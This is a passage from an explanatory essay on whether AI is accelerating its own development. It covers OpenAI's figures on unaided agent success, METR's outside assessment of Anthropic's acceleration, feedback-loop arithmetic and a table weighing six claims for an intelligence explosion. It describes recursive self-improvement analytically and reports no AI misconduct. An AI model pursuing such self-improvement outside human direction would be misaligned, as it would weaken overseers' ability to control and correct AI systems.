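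A model's initial ability also limits what it can learn from training. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes eight attempts, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of producing anything to reward. It needs easier problems first, as Avida's programs did before they could evolve EQU. Reinforcement learning can extend the abilities a model gained in pretraining, but in these experiments it builds on skills the model already has.

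### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

Reinforcement learning improves a model with a method that people designed. Bootstrapping requires AI to improve the methods too. Most figures on how much AI does this come from AI companies, and outsiders can't check them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often its coding agents (models that can write and run programs over many steps) complete research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their unaided success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The rates differ greatly by type of work, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives two of them.

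| Type of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

Because of these differences, the overall rate can change even if the agents don't. Suppose monitoring makes up a tenth of the tasks and the code in the last row makes up the rest, giving an overall rate of about 30 per cent. If researchers learn what agents are good at and monitoring grows to four-tenths of the tasks, the rate rises to 47 per cent without any improvement in either kind of work. OpenAI warns that part of its increase may have happened this way, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The overall rate could also understate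 improvement if researchers give better agents harder tasks.

Use of the agents has grown faster than their success. In October the agents did 5.7 "agent-workdays" per researcher per day, eleven times as much as in May. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Jeremy Kahn (2026) described OpenAI's earlier figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday as three days of "research output". But the figure measures effort, so two agents that each spend eight hours failing to fix the same bug count as two agent-workdays.

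A better idea of how useful the agents are comes from a survey in which 101 research staff said how much of their team they would give up for three months to keep them. The median answer was 40 per cent. If the remaining 60 per cent could do as much with agents as the whole team could without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is much lower than eleven times, though it rests on a hypothetical choice.

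OpenAI also asked who had come up with the ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the report, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his main idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections from a small number of people, but they are more direct evidence about bootstrapping than the amount of code is.

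So far, the effect on OpenAI's results looks small. On OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the whole field since late 2024. However, much of the rise in agents' use is too recent to have affected a finished model.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

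Anthropic's results suggest a much larger acceleration, and they come with an outside assessment. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including test scores for unreleased models and figures for training computation, and interviewed about fifteen staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes extensively from the report that METR published on 5 November. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for bootstrapping.)

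Using Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI but stresses how uncertain this is. The figure is AI's share of the increase in speed, not its share of the research. If Anthropic's progress used to run at a speed of 1 and now runs at 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and without AI the speed would be 1.2. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and would account for 40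 per cent of the total.

METR is confident that training computation did not start growing faster, which rules out one explanation for the acceleration other than AI. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, and METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, a return to normal would also look like an acceleration. The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, on which reinforcement learning works best.

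Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal polls, people using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026). METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. But they needn't contradict a doubling, because in the factory formula from the debate about chips, with ρ at −0.4 and computing power unchanged, 12 times as much thinking makes progress only 2.6 times as fast.

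Measuring the amount of code written has the same problem. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the increase still implies each researcher gets more than twice as much done, provided a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with him.

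The public can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explaining the removals. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Its estimate is better than a self-reported one because people outside the company drew the conclusion. But the estimate rests on Anthropic's data, METR's own team did not fully agree on how to read that data, and readers have to trust METR's judgement.

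Outside access made a difference. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR said that the risk report Anthropic published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

### A strong loop that still needs pushing

A doubling of speed does not show that the loop now sustains itself. Earlier in 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each extra point on the capabilities index raises research productivity by 9 per cent, but a self-sustaining loop would need a gain of 15 per cent.

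With a feedback of 9 parts in 15, or 0.6, each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large. If people start with an improvement of 1, the total is

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 2.5

Progress could therefore settle at 2.5 times the speed it would have without feedback, as long as staff and computing power kept growing as before. If they stopped growing, progress would slow. In terms of Fermi's reactor, k is 0.6, so the reaction needs a steady supply of neutrons from outside.

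METR's estimate for Anthropic is what we would expect from a loop of roughly this strength. But the models have improved since Cunningham and colleagues made their estimate, and the feedback may have grown with them. Even a small increase would matter, because the same sum comes to 5 at 0.8 and 10 at 0.9, and has no limit at 1. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it is not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

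Mowshowitz concludes, more alarmingly, that a "naive extrapolation" puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He also points out that well-informed observers had expected a much smaller speed-up, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow change, but it gives less support for extrapolating from one company's results over one year, particularly when the acceleration is clear only if the company's unreleased models are included.

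### Minutes at work, hours on the test

Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that such extrapolations rely on the wrong measurements. METR's best-known chart shows the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. For Claude Mythos Preview, that length is four hours at 80 per cent success. Naam found from OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own staff's tasks that agents reach 80 per cent only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolating METR's chart to the companies' current models would give tasks 33 and 41 times as long.

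Some of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR's times are for skilled programmers new to the problem, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. An 80 per cent standard also gives a low figure if agents fail some tasks for reasons unrelated to length, as OpenAI's results suggest they do. If agents failed at a steady rate per hour, 46 per cent success on three-hour tasks would imply 21 per cent on six-hour tasks, but OpenAI reports 35 per cent for tasks of about six hours. Its agents seem to fail partly because of the kind of work, so they fail even short tasks of some kinds.

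A gap of 33 times is also only about five doublings, so if task length doubled every four months, agents at work would reach the chart's level in less than two years. Naam replies that they are improving more slowly than that. Between June and October, the 80 per cent length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening. Four months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, can't establish a trend. But Naam's figures come from actual AI research, and forecasts of automated research should account for them.

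The experiment *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) supports his view. Salvaggio describes how researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents managed the engineering, but they were poor at choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle a question, and they did not start again when an approach had clearly failed. The experiment covered only two papers and mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer among the best models. Still, OpenAI's researchers report much the same weaknesses in their newer agents, including poor research judgement.

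Jakub Pachocki's explanation of OpenAI's progress is also more cautious than METR's account of Anthropic's. In a footnote to his essay on the loss, he credits automation with only part of its steep fall in 2026 and long-term investment with most of it, The Free Press Journal reports. This needn't conflict with METR's 80 per cent. Pachocki was explaining the loss of base models, which may reflect research that began years ago, while METR was explaining test scores after all stages of training, where a new method can have an effect within weeks. He also says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models, and that an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could begin as soon as 2027. He is well placed to know what caused OpenAI's past progress, but his statement about 2027 is a forecast.

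### The six claims against the record

The table compares this evidence with the six claims that an argument for an explosion has to defend.

| Claim | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The system is competent at the work that improves systems | Supported for well-defined tasks. Counts against it for choosing questions and judging results |
| Its improvements reach the process that produces abilities | Some support, mostly from OpenAI's own account of GPT-6.2 Astra |
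| Each round makes possible another at least as large | Open. The one rough estimate of the feedback is below the necessary level |
| Something outside the system tells better from worse | Supported for games, code and much of mathematics. Open for research without a quick check |
| Compute, data and experiments do not become the limit | Open. METR saw no limit within a year but is not confident, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence |
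| Gains carry over to other fields | Weak support. The programming exercises in *Absolute Zero* improved mathematics, which is also easy to check |

The claim about the size of each round matters most for an explosion, and is also the one companies could do most to settle. OpenAI and Anthropic have published how much their staff use and value AI, but neither has published a comparison of how much research similar teams complete with successive models.
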